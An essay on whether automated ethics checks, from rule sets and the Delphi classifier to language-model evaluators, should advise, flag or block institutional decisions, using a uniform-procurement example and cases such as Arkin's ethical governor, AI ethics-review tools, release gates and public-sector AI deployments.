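# Should automated ethics checks be able to block institutional decisions?

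## What an automated ethics check is

An automated ethics check is software that compares a proposed decision with stated moral norms and returns a verdict of acceptable, doubtful or unacceptable. Some checks also give a score or brief reasons. The software can be a simple list of if-then rules, but today it often runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Organisations already use AI for similar work. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) lists banks that use it to catch fraud and money laundering, and governments and charities that see promise in it for ethical procurement.

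A check's verdict can serve as advice to the people deciding, hold the decision until someone reviews it, or stop it outright. Whether institutions should let software do more than advise is contested, and the answer depends largely on what the check contains and who put it there.

### A purchase of uniforms

Suppose a public authority has a rule against buying anything that involves forced labour. Its purchasing office wants to order uniforms for several thousand staff. The cheapest bidder is a garment company that sews part of each order itself and subcontracts the rest. It has not named the subcontractors, and nobody at the authority knows who they are or how they treat their workers. Before signing, the office runs the purchase through an ethics check.

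The check works on a description of the purchase, which an officer types in or a database supplies. Here, the description includes the supplier's name, the price, the factories the supplier has declared and its latest audit report, but the subcontractor field is blank. The check's result depends on this description. If the officer writes only "uniforms from an audited supplier", even an excellent check will probably pass an order that it would have queried on a fuller description.

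The other input is the value set, which consists of the norms, weights and thresholds that the check applies. Here it may contain one norm, the ban on forced labour, or several weighted norms (child labour, safe working conditions, cost to the taxpayer). The authority can adopt existing norms instead of inventing its own. Nyilasy and colleagues point to the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights and the OECD's guidance for garments and footwear. But a computer can't test "no forced labour" as it stands, so somebody has to translate it into conditions that a computer can test.

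*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) describes how to do that translation openly. Designers state what honouring a value means in a given setting, using sentences of the form "X counts as Y in context C". They then turn each of these norms into a requirement on data that a machine can verify. In the paper's example, a system advises a bank on mortgages. From the customer's point of view, revealing only the personal information available to the tax agency counts as respecting privacy, so the requirement is that no other type of data enters the system. Similarly, the authority might decide that an independent labour audit of every factory within the past twelve months counts as avoiding forced labour in garment purchases. The machine would then check the audit dates. A factory could pass a recent audit and still use forced labour, but because the norm and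 the requirement are written down, people can see this gap and argue about it.

The evaluator is the component that compares the description with the value set. The evidence is seldom conclusive, so the check also needs thresholds. For example, the evaluator might output a probability that the order breaks the rule, and the authority might treat anything below 0.1 as acceptable, anything above 0.6 as unacceptable, and anything in between as doubtful. If the uniform order scores 0.3 because its subcontractors are unknown, it is doubtful. If the lower threshold were 0.4 instead, the same order would be acceptable on the same evidence. Whoever sets the two thresholds therefore has a large say in which suppliers are approved, even though the choice can look like a technical setting.

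The check ends with a verdict. "Doubtful" seems right for the uniforms, because the file contains no sign of forced labour but no good reason to rule it out. A verdict is much more useful when it gives a reason, such as "subcontractors not named", because the office can then call and ask for the names.

### Three kinds of evaluator

An evaluator can consist of explicit rules. The authority's might have three: return "unacceptable" if any declared factory is on the exclusion list, return "doubtful" if the supplier has not named all its subcontractors, and otherwise return "acceptable". The second rule would rate the uniforms "doubtful", and anyone reading the rules could see why. It would also give that rating to a supplier whose only unnamed subcontractor is a local embroidery shop that sews on the badges, because rules can only take account of circumstances that someone wrote a field for.

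A classifier instead learns from examples. People label many situations as right or wrong, and training adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels. The hope is that its outputs will also match the labels people would give to new situations. The best-known case is Delphi, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). To build it, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a network of 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, pooled from existing datasets. Many of the situations came from Reddit forums and an advice column, and crowdworkers supplied the judgements. For any situation a user types in, Delphi returns a class (positive, discretionary or negative) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

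On examples held back from training, Delphi's answers matched human judgement 92.8% of the time, but its accuracy on free-form questions was 80.4% when the team scored the three classes separately and 93.5% when it merged "positive" with "discretionary". The middle class, "discretionary", means "up to the individual", not "doubtful", but an authority that wants three verdicts should still ask for three-class accuracy. Delphi's outputs also changed with details that ought not to matter. It called practising the drums "okay" at 12:00 or 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30.

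Delphi would assess the uniform purchase by predicting what its annotators would have said about buying from a supplier with unknown subcontractors. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that those annotators were mostly educated white crowdworkers in the United States. None of them had the authority's rule in mind. A classifier's values are spread across its training labels, so the authority cannot amend them by editing a sentence. It could train a classifier on its own past purchases, but that classifier would reproduce whatever earlier purchasing officers had overlooked.

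The remaining option is a language model with written principles. It receives the rule in plain words and the whole tender file, with an instruction to compare the two and explain the result. In the uniforms case, a capable model would probably detect that the audit covers only the supplier's main factory, connect this with a mention of subcontracting deep in the bid, and return "doubtful" with a list of questions. It can handle free text and cases that nobody foresaw, and the authority can change the value set by rewriting a paragraph. Its weakness is that its interpretation of the authority's words, such as "forced labour", depends heavily on its training, and a different model or a reworded instruction may produce a different reading.

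These types can be combined. The 2025 Delphi paper describes a hybrid that splits a situation into its parts, runs Delphi on each part and on paraphrases of the whole, and adds judgements from ten written moral rules. A solver then looks for the final judgement that leaves the fewest contradictions. The hybrid was meant to prevent errors like the original Delphi's rating of "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as okay. In that case, a written rule against killing can counter the positive associations of job creation.

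### Applying a rule and settling one

So far the authority has used its check for moral compliance, which means applying norms that someone with authority has already adopted. Moral decision-making means settling what the norms should be, or how to weigh them when they conflict. Nyilasy and colleagues base their argument on this distinction. In one of their examples, forced labour, they argue that the software enforces a rule people have already agreed on rather than deciding whether forced labour is wrong, and that its advantage over a human officer is procedural. The work still takes some skill, which they break into knowing the standards, knowing where in a supply chain abuses tend to occur, checking suppliers' disclosures against other data, avoiding conflicts of interest, and keeping records for an auditor.

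This distinction is useful, but it isn't fixed. Suppose the garment company, under pressure, names a subcontractor whose machinists come from abroad. Each borrowed about eight months' wages to pay the recruiter who found her the job, and the factory deducts the repayments from her pay. The machinists signed their contracts willingly, and nobody locks the gates, but a machinist who quits early still owes the money and has no other way to earn it. Is this forced labour?

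One can say no, because she agreed to the terms and may leave. One can also say that a debt she can't repay anywhere else holds her in place about as well as a locked gate would. The authority's rule is compatible with both readings, so any evaluator that returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable" relies on a choice the rule doesn't settle. The three kinds of evaluator differ mainly in who makes that choice and when. With explicit rules, the person who wrote them made it, either by including a line about debt or by never thinking of debt and so letting such orders through. With a classifier, the annotators made it while looking at other situations. With a language model, the reading emerges case by case, as the model gives its verdict, probably in a fluent paragraph that presents a new interpretation as plain application of the rule. I find the last the most worrying because it is the hardest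 to notice.

The language model's version is the most worrying, because it is the hardest to notice.

An officer who reads "unacceptable: the workers are in debt bondage" cannot tell from the sentence that the authority never adopted a position on debt.

A check can stay within compliance here by returning "doubtful" and giving as its reason that the rule doesn't cover recruitment debts. Someone with the authority can then add a glass-box statement that a recruitment debt above one month's wages counts as forced labour in garment contracts. After that, checking such orders is a matter of compliance again. Writing the statement is moral decision-making. It involves weighing consequences as well as defining a term, because cancelling the order may leave the machinists with the debt and without the wages. People will disagree about where to set the threshold and who may set it.

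### Legal checks and product reviews

A legal compliance check can run on the same software with a different value set. Its norms come from legislation, which courts ultimately interpret, while the norms in an ethics check come from the institution's own commitments, which the institution has to interpret itself. Aler Tubella and colleagues treat compliance with the law as a minimum that an ethical approach goes beyond. The uniforms order may break the authority's rule even if it is lawful, the supplier has no conviction and no statute obliges it to name its subcontractors. The legal and ethics checks overlap once the authority writes its ban into the contract, because a breach then has legal consequences too.

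An ethics check examines a single decision and runs again for the next one, whereas an ethics review before an AI product's release considers what data went into the product, whom it might harm, and whether it should go on sale. The check software could pass such a review and still return a bad verdict on the uniforms. The glass box is a borderline case because the decisions it monitors come from an AI system, but it too examines what the system does in use.

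### From the ethical governor to Delphi

The idea grew out of machine ethics, the study of how to build moral norms into machines. The philosopher James Moor gave the field its standard vocabulary with four kinds of ethical agent, which Czyszczoń (2025) lists as ethical impact, implicit, explicit and full moral agents. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose use has moral consequences. An implicit agent has good behaviour built into its design, as a cash machine does when it pays out the right sum. An explicit agent represents moral norms and reasons from them, and a full agent would have the consciousness and free will that people ascribe to one another. A rule-based ethics check is an explicit agent. Delphi is harder to classify because it outputs moral judgements without containing any identifiable norm.

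Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, later built a check that could block decisions. Around 2009 he and two colleagues demonstrated, in simulation only, an "ethical governor" for armed drones, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes a strike and the hardware that would carry it out. It turns sensor and mission data into simple statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital. A logic program tests these statements against two sets of constraints, one for the laws of war and one for the mission's rules of engagement. Changing the laws-of-war set requires two-key permission. A strike goes ahead only if it violates no prohibition, the rules of engagement require it, and the expected collateral damage stays under a limit that rises with the target's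 military importance. Otherwise the governor suppresses the strike and reports which constraint blocked it.

In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its permitted zone, and the governor withheld fire because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, the governor searched for a release point that would spare a hospital and an apartment building, then allowed the drone to bomb a convoy, although people in a nearby taxi might die. The governor has the same parts as the uniforms check and the same weaknesses. Its designers acknowledged that the limits on collateral damage were purely hypothetical numbers. They also assumed that the drone could identify its targets accurately, which is like assuming that the supplier's list of factories is true. When the technology writer Paul Hyman asked whether the US Defense Department meant to use the design, Arkin answered,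 "You have to ask them".

The glass box, a decade later, dropped the requirement that anyone understand the system. It checks only inputs and outputs, so it can be used on a neural network as easily as on a set of rules. But a machine must be able to verify every norm quickly and with little computation, which excludes more norms than one might expect. A minimum guarantee to each mortgage applicant can be checked from that applicant's file, while a guarantee that similar applicants receive similar treatment requires data on many applicants over time. Aler Tubella and colleagues also warn that a box whose checks are too coarse may block behaviour that complies.

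Delphi then made the idea famous and somewhat notorious. AI2 put it online as "Ask Delphi" on 14 October 2021, according to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021), and anyone could type in a situation and get a judgement. AI2 (2021) reported millions of inputs in the first few weeks. Visitors soon got it to give racist and sexist answers, and some that were just silly. The Carnegie Council, an ethics non-profit, noted that Delphi labelled it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion.

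The usual account, that the public mistook Delphi, a research model, for an oracle, is only partly fair to the public. Jiang and colleagues did set out to describe people's moral judgments, and they disclaimed any aim of prescribing what people ought to do. But the Carnegie Council recalls that the site was "initially billed" as a moral machine, that a disclaimer appeared within days, and that three checkboxes of terms and conditions followed shortly after. Jiang and colleagues revised the paper after the reaction, and that revision contains their firm statement that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority or a source of ethical advice.

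In that revision they compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports what people in different countries believe without endorsing it. They also distinguish descriptive claims, such as "people think abandoning babies is bad", from prescriptive ones, such as "abandoning babies is bad". Delphi's answers took the prescriptive form. Visitors to Ask Delphi saw "it's wrong" rather than percentages by country, which is how the survey presents its results.

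## Advice, flag and block: how much a verdict decides

Visitors to Ask Delphi read "it's wrong" and then did as they liked. If the authority's purchasing system returned the same words about the uniforms, the order might go ahead anyway, wait for a manager, or stop for good. The same software, with the same error rate, could lead to any of these outcomes, depending on the institution's rule for acting on the verdict. The institution can change that rule without changing the software.

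### Four degrees of effect

A check's power depends on who sees its verdict, what the verdict stops, who can override it, and what they must do or risk to override it. These factors distinguish four levels of power.

| Degree | Who sees the verdict | What it stops | Who can proceed against it, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research component | Only the people studying the check | Nothing | Nobody needs to |
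| Advice | The decision-maker or the applicant | Nothing | Whoever receives it, without giving reasons |
| Flag | The decision-maker and a named reviewer | The decision, until the reviewer has looked at it | The reviewer, for some time and a signature |
| Block | The decision-maker and a defined authority | The decision, indefinitely | Only that authority, through a recorded override |

Suppose the check returns "doubtful: subcontractors not named" for the uniforms. If the check is a research component, its verdict goes to a database that only a research team can open. The purchasing officer never learns of it and signs the contract the same afternoon. Months later, the team can compare the verdict with what has since emerged about the factories, which is the purpose of a silent trial.

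When the verdict is advisory, it appears on the officer's screen beside the price and the delivery date. She can call the supplier for the names or sign without them, and she doesn't have to explain her choice in the file.

A flag would freeze the order until the head of purchasing had reviewed it. The head could release it, perhaps after the supplier had answered, and the head's name would then go on the record. This would take a few days and a signature, although a reviewer in a hurry could reduce the review to a single click.

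Under a block, neither of them can release the order. The authority's rules might give that power to the deputy director alone, who would have to record a reason that auditors can read. If the deputy director is on leave, the new uniforms arrive late and the staff start the winter in last year's.

An authority can also combine the degrees, letting acceptable orders pass, flagging doubtful ones and blocking unacceptable ones. The thresholds then determine who makes the decision. The uniform order scored 0.3, which made it doubtful. Lowering the upper threshold from 0.6 to 0.25 would block the order on the same evidence and move the decision from the head of purchasing to the deputy director.

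A verdict's binding effect is its power to change what the institution may do next. Formally, a research component and advice have no binding effect, a flag has some, and a block has more.

### Advice to researchers and to their reviewers

Studies on human participants need approval from a research ethics committee (called an institutional review board in the United States) before they start. Two recent proposals involve similar software, but one would use it within the committee's review and the other outside it.

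*EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) describes a prototype for social scientists, who in Austria often have no ethics committee to apply to and little training in research ethics. A researcher chooses a field and a country and pastes in a proposal. The system sends these to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, with structured instructions, and returns a report in 30 to 60 seconds. The report covers principles that every study must meet, such as informed consent and confidentiality, and others that matter only in some studies, such as trauma-informed methods. It also gives a risk score from 1 to 5 and suggests fixes.

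Grohmann, who heads a research ethics committee, confines EthicAlly to the work before submission and says it plays no part in committee decisions. By the three questions, it is advice, because the applicant sees the report, the report doesn't stop anything, and the applicant can ignore it without penalty. But advice to applicants can still end a study. A doctoral student who gets a 5 may drop the project, and then no committee hears of it and, unlike with a block, there is no record to check for error.

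*Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model within the ethics review itself. The model would be further trained on a board's past decisions, minutes and policies, and could search those documents while it works. It would screen incoming applications for gaps, propose how much scrutiny each one needs, and write a preliminary report with a tentative weighing of risks and benefits. It would also compare the board's draft decisions with its precedents and answer members' questions during deliberation. People would still make the difficult judgement calls and final determinations.

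These jobs carry more power than the word "support" suggests. The screening job sorts applications into "exempt", "expedited" and "full board". If staff accept a mistaken "exempt", the full board never discusses the study, so the advice has removed the human judgement meant to catch its errors. The comparison with precedent is close to a flag. When a draft decision departs from past ones, the model prompts the board to justify the departure or think again, and a request for reasons is harder to ignore than a suggestion.

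Joel Seah, who co-wrote the paper, concedes much of this. In SPIRIT's *Chat-IRB?*, an interview for a research-ethics newsletter, he separates "mundane" uses, such as summaries, from substantive ones, which he says will invariably influence what boards decide. Grohmann had already objected to an earlier version of the proposal as a step towards partly automating review, with nobody clearly responsible if a mistake harms a participant. The published paper leaves the final decision to the board, but when it appeared nobody had evidence of how much the board would still be deciding in practice. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call for pilot studies. Seah told Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, that boards were not yet using generative AI in their reviews and that he expected commercial boards to be the first to do so.

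### Gates that stop a release

The strongest effect on offer comes from a preprint of September 2026. Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, propose a gate that an AI model must pass before its developer can release it. This is a product review rather than a check on a single decision, but it shows clearly what a block looks like when someone writes it as arithmetic. The Moral Check Index of a model is

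$$\text{MCI} = G \times (0.35\,S_1 + 0.35\,S_2 + 0.30\,S_3)$$

Each $S$ is a score from 0 to 100. $S_1$ measures how well the team forecast and stress-tested the ways the model could fail. $S_2$ measures justification, or whether each safety constraint traces back to a written, approved value. $S_3$ covers monitoring after release. The tripwire, $G$, equals 1 if the model has breached no critical limit, such as a ban on helping with cyberattacks, and 0 otherwise. Release requires an index of at least 80 and a $G$ of 1.

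In the preprint's worked example, scores of 82, 88 and 79 are weighted and added (28.7 + 30.8 + 23.7) to give an index of 83.2, and the model passes. If the model had breached one critical limit, the index would be zero and the release software would quarantine it, whatever its other scores. The lead safety engineer, an oversight board and the chief compliance officer must also sign with cryptographic keys.

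Amin and colleagues want to stop a good score in one area from making up for a bad one elsewhere, and they call such compensation structurally impossible under their index. The index rules it out only when a score falls below 75, the minimum for each of the three areas. At or above that minimum, a high score can still offset lower ones. A model with 75 for foresight, 75 for justification and 100 for monitoring gets 82.5 overall and passes.

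They also call the tripwire unbypassable, which makes it stronger than a block as defined here, because some authority can override a block. That is attractive if one worries about executives pressuring engineers, but much less so if the tripwire fires by mistake, because no one could override it.

Nobody knows yet whether the index prevents harm. In the conclusion, the authors call for field studies comparing incidents and user harm under such gates with those under ordinary monitoring after release. They also concede that the weights are normative choices. Their literature review needs checking too, because the number of retrieved records is 4,286 in the text but 589 in the table of search results.

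*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes similar gates at every stage from data collection to monitoring. One tests performance and safety, another legal and procedural compliance, and a third carbon and water use. Thresholds determine whether a model moves forward or rolls back. This framework has not been validated yet either, but Catapang fixes the criteria for success in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the thresholds afterwards to make the results look good.

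The authority could use the tripwire when buying uniforms. Bids would earn weighted scores for price, quality and delivery, but a declared factory on the exclusion list would set the total to zero, so no discount could make up for it. However, it is unclear whether the actual order breaches the rule, and the tripwire can only pass or block it. Whoever programs it must decide whether an unnamed subcontractor counts as a breach. Counting it would block many innocent suppliers, while ignoring it would let this order through.

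### Seats, votes and tenders

Some public bodies have already given AI a place in their decisions, and the titles can be misleading in both directions.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund runs the check most similar to the one in the uniforms case. The fund is worth $2.2 trillion and holds stakes in around 7,200 companies. It follows a benchmark index, so it has to screen new companies when the index adds them. Since 2025, according to CNA's *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks*, it has used language models to screen every company on the day it enters the equity portfolio. The models search public information, including small local-language outlets, and within 24 hours "flag" possible links to forced labour, corruption or fraud.

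This is advice under the definitions used here, because the fund has already bought the shares when the verdict arrives and it is too late to hold the purchase. People then check the information before any investment or risk decision, the fund says in cash.ch's *Norwegens Staatsfonds setzt auf KI zur Früherkennung von Investmentrisiken*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The fund also says it has several times sold a holding before the wider market reacted, but this is its own account of avoided losses and doesn't include how many warnings were wrong or how many bad companies were missed. Advice that arrives after a purchase is more useful for shares than for uniforms, because a fund can sell a listed stake quickly, whereas an authority that learns of forced labour a day after signing has to get out of a contract.

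Kazakhstan went further, at least formally, in October 2025, when its state holding fund, Samruk-Kazyna, made an AI system called SKAI an independent voting member of its board. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) reported that SKAI had taken part in six meetings by early January 2026. Each meeting had three to seven items, and SKAI gave an opinion and voted on every item. The fund's managing director for digitalisation said that SKAI, like the other members, had voted in favour of practically all of them.

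A vote doesn't fit neatly into any of the four degrees. Every member sees it, but it can block a decision only when the other members are split closely enough for one vote to matter, and they don't have to explain outvoting it. On somewhere between 18 and 42 items, SKAI seems to have had almost no chance to change an outcome. Its written opinions may have mattered more, if members read them before voting, but we can't tell from the voting record.

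Giving software a seat on the board may itself be unlawful. An association of minority shareholders asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator about this, and TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported the answer on 15 January 2026. The regulator said that under the law on joint-stock companies only a natural person can be a director, with no exception for state-owned companies. It added that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal responsibility. An institution could still let software block decisions without giving it a seat, because somebody else would then answer for the block.

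Albania made the largest promise in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a "virtual minister" for public procurement. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, but the government gave no details of human oversight. Taken literally, this would give the software more power than a block, because it would choose the winner as well as stop bad bids. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that Rama has also said the government is not delegating final decisions. It adds that prosecutors put the director and deputy director of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest, in a corruption investigation that includes allegations of tender rigging.

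The later announcements are more modest, and the best-known case of software with power over public contracts is, for now, only a plan for software that advises. Late in 2026 Rama presented a new centralised procurement system. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government release, says that Diella is to oversee technical specifications, cost ceilings and the evaluation of bids, using more than 40 public registers, and that humans will still make the decisions. It also says that work on building the system is only about to start. An earlier release from the agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement. Diella still keeps its title, and 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that the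 "minister" introduced the new system by video.

### Advice that people nearly always follow

Conversely, a verdict that is formally advice can settle nearly every case, which makes it binding in practice. From 2014, for example, Poland's job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, reported in 2019 that clerks had questioned fewer than one in a hundred results.

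That figure isn't conclusive by itself. If the software were right 99 times in 100, clerks who questioned one result in a hundred would be doing their job well. The useful number is how often people accept wrong verdicts, and measuring it requires knowing which verdicts are wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately false. The least experienced readers got 79.7% of cases right when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it that one could have seen. Experience reduced the bias, but even the very experienced readers got most of the misleading cases wrong.

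The result bears on ethics review because many review boards may resemble the inexperienced radiologists. Seah points out to Kusterbeck that doctors who use a diagnostic tool have the training to question it, while many boards have no research ethicist or moral philosopher. In the SPIRIT interview, Seah also says that some deference might be warranted if a tool proved accurate and a board lacked expertise. That seems right in principle, but it would make the tool's verdicts binding in practice, and by design, so the institution should then hold them to the standard it would apply to a block.

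Officials do not always defer to algorithms more than to human advisers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not follow the algorithm more in any of the experiments. Because the comparison was with a human adviser, the results do not rule out that people followed both too readily.

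In the second experiment, however, participants were more likely to follow advice about a person when it matched a stereotype about that person's group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the scandal may have made them more careful than usual.

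In the uniforms case, selective adherence would mean that an officer accepts "doubtful" for a garment factory in Bangladesh but overrides the same verdict for one in Italy. Her override record could look healthy because she often disagrees with the software, even though her overrides make the outcomes less fair.

Ordinary incentives, like automation bias, encourage people to follow the verdict. If the officer turns away a good supplier because the verdict was "doubtful", hardly anyone will notice. But if she approves the supplier and a newspaper later finds forced labour, the log will show that she overrode the verdict. No rule forbids her to sign, but she would have to be rather brave to do it. An institution that wants verdicts to remain advisory therefore has to protect people who reject them for good reasons.

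### Flags that nobody reads

People who see too many irrelevant warnings get used to dismissing them and start to dismiss relevant ones too. Hospital prescribing software, for example, warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were sensible, since a warning can be correct but irrelevant to the patient.

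Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary-care clinicians in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017). With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance.

An authority that flags every order with an unnamed subcontractor should expect the same. The head of purchasing will probably phone the suppliers if she gets two such flags a month, but if she gets forty a day, most of them about the embroidery shop that sews on the badges, she will learn to release the orders without reading the flags, and the order for the uniforms will go through with the rest. The check would still hold every flagged order and every release would be signed, so an auditor who looked only at procedure would find nothing wrong.

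Making a warning harder to dismiss changes behaviour, but it can also cause harm. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom et al., 2010) describes a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians. It tested an alert that nearly prevented doctors from prescribing a blood thinner together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Clinicians responded as intended to 57.2% of the alerts, against 13.5% under usual practice. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. A purchasing authority would rarely face harm that quick, but it has the same choice between a warning that people can easily dismiss and one that sometimes blocks a decision that should go ahead.

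Seah argues that the delay caused by an extra flag is justified if the software has found a real problem that the board used to miss. This is true of each such flag on its own, but reviewers work through flags in a queue, and they may give a good flag that follows thirty bad ones no more attention than they gave the bad ones.

In the Moral Check preprint, Amin and colleagues cite research that tired reviewers approve decisions without scrutiny, and they offer the automatic tripwire as a remedy. But everything the tripwire doesn't catch still depends on three human signatures, and a cryptographic key proves only who signed, not how carefully they reviewed the decision.

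### What the law treats as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an institution can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer returns; the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

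In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked about her score, and SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied a number while the lender decided. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the protection against automated decisions would cover neither SCHUFA's scoring nor the lender's use of the score.

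This legal doctrine treats verdicts as de facto binding if customers nearly always follow them, so a vendor of ethics checks can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by labelling its verdicts advice. National courts still have to work out how strong that reliance must be. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead.

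The uniforms order would probably fall outside all this, because Article 22 protects natural persons and the bidder is a company. A self-employed tailor bidding for the alterations might have a claim, if losing the contract affected her seriously enough. The machinists, who have most at stake, are not the people about whom the authority is deciding. (Whether those affected can demand an explanation is a separate issue.)

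Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and access to public benefits. The list does not include public purchasing. California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions is closer to Article 22 and raises the same difficulty of deciding how much a manager must do for a decision not to count as AI-only.

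All these rules rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He argues that the requirement also makes faulty software easier to defend, because an agency can point to the human in the process and blame that person when something goes wrong. The mammography results support his first claim. The second is harder to test, but the head of purchasing who gets forty flags a day could be blamed in this way.

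Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its staff can oversee it, and then let the public review the case. The purchasing authority could start by including some deliberately wrong verdicts in a trial and counting how many its officers catch.

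## The case for binding checks: consistency, conflicts of interest and commitment

Green's doubts about human oversight cut both ways. If officials often miss the software's mistakes, they probably miss suppliers' breaches too, because they have the same pile of files and the same manager waiting for the order. The case for letting verdicts bind starts from this weakness in people. It has four premises:

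1. The institution has already adopted the norm.
2. The people who apply it often fail, through self-interest, overwork or inconsistency.
3. A check applies the norm more evenly and gains nothing from a breach.
4. When advice is costly to follow, people ignore it.

The verdict should therefore be binding. Nyilasy and colleagues defend much of this argument when they recommend AI for moral compliance, although they don't ask whether it should be able to block a manager's decision.

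In the uniforms case, the authority adopted its ban on forced labour when no order depended on it. Now winter is coming, the garment company has made the lowest bid, and the purchasing officer has a savings target. A binding check would hold the authority to its earlier decision. Economists call this a commitment device, an arrangement by which people limit their own later choices because they expect to be tempted.

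Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs more support. A block also stops some acceptable orders, and the harm from that has to be smaller than the harm from the breaches it prevents. A milder remedy might work just as well. The authority has adopted the words "no forced labour" but has taken no position on recruitment debts, so the claim that the norm is already settled is only partly true even here.

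### The same protocol before different committees

Researchers can test how consistent research ethics committees are by sending one protocol to several of them. Purchasing offices are harder to test because they almost never judge the same tender twice.

For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi sent the same application to 12 UK committees whose members didn't know it was a test. The trial would compare two common practices for premature babies, stopping milk feeds during a blood transfusion or continuing them, and would enrol every eligible baby unless the parents opted out. After correspondence with the researchers, nine committees approved the trial. The other three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid. Two of these committees picked at random would disagree about 41% of the time (2 ×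 9/12 × 3/11). Only 27 of the 88 committees invited had agreed to take part, so these 12 may not be typical.

*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two exercises in which England's Health Research Authority gave many committees the same real application. On a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections, nine of 15 committees gave a provisional opinion, which asks for changes, and six gave an unfavourable one. On a study of sleeping boxes for newborns, the split among 20 committees was 15 to five. The committees knew it was an exercise and could not question the researchers, and some might have given a milder opinion in a real review. But the minutes did not show why similar discussions had led to different opinions.

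Trace and Kolstoe also measured how far the committees worried about the same things, and included Gale's twelve. They called a concern a "top theme" if more than half the committees in an exercise raised it, and gave each committee the score

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{top themes the committee raised}}{\text{all themes the committee raised}}$$

The averages were 0.23 for the herbal medicine, 0.35 for the sleeping boxes and 0.32 for the premature babies. Only one of the 47 committees scored above 0.5. So most of what a typical committee raised had not occurred to most of the others, or had not seemed worth recording.

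The score that makes the committees look bad rewards consistency, even when reviews miss serious problems. A committee lowers its score by mentioning a dangerous flaw that no other committee noticed. Software that raised the same eight points every time would score very well, even if it always missed that flaw.

The disagreement over the premature babies, which is some of the best evidence that people apply norms inconsistently, is also weaker evidence than it seems. There was no agreed rule on opt-out consent, so the three committees that rejected the trial were not applying one carelessly, and Gale and colleagues concluded that committees needed guidance on it. A check could have made the twelve verdicts uniform only by settling the question for the committees.

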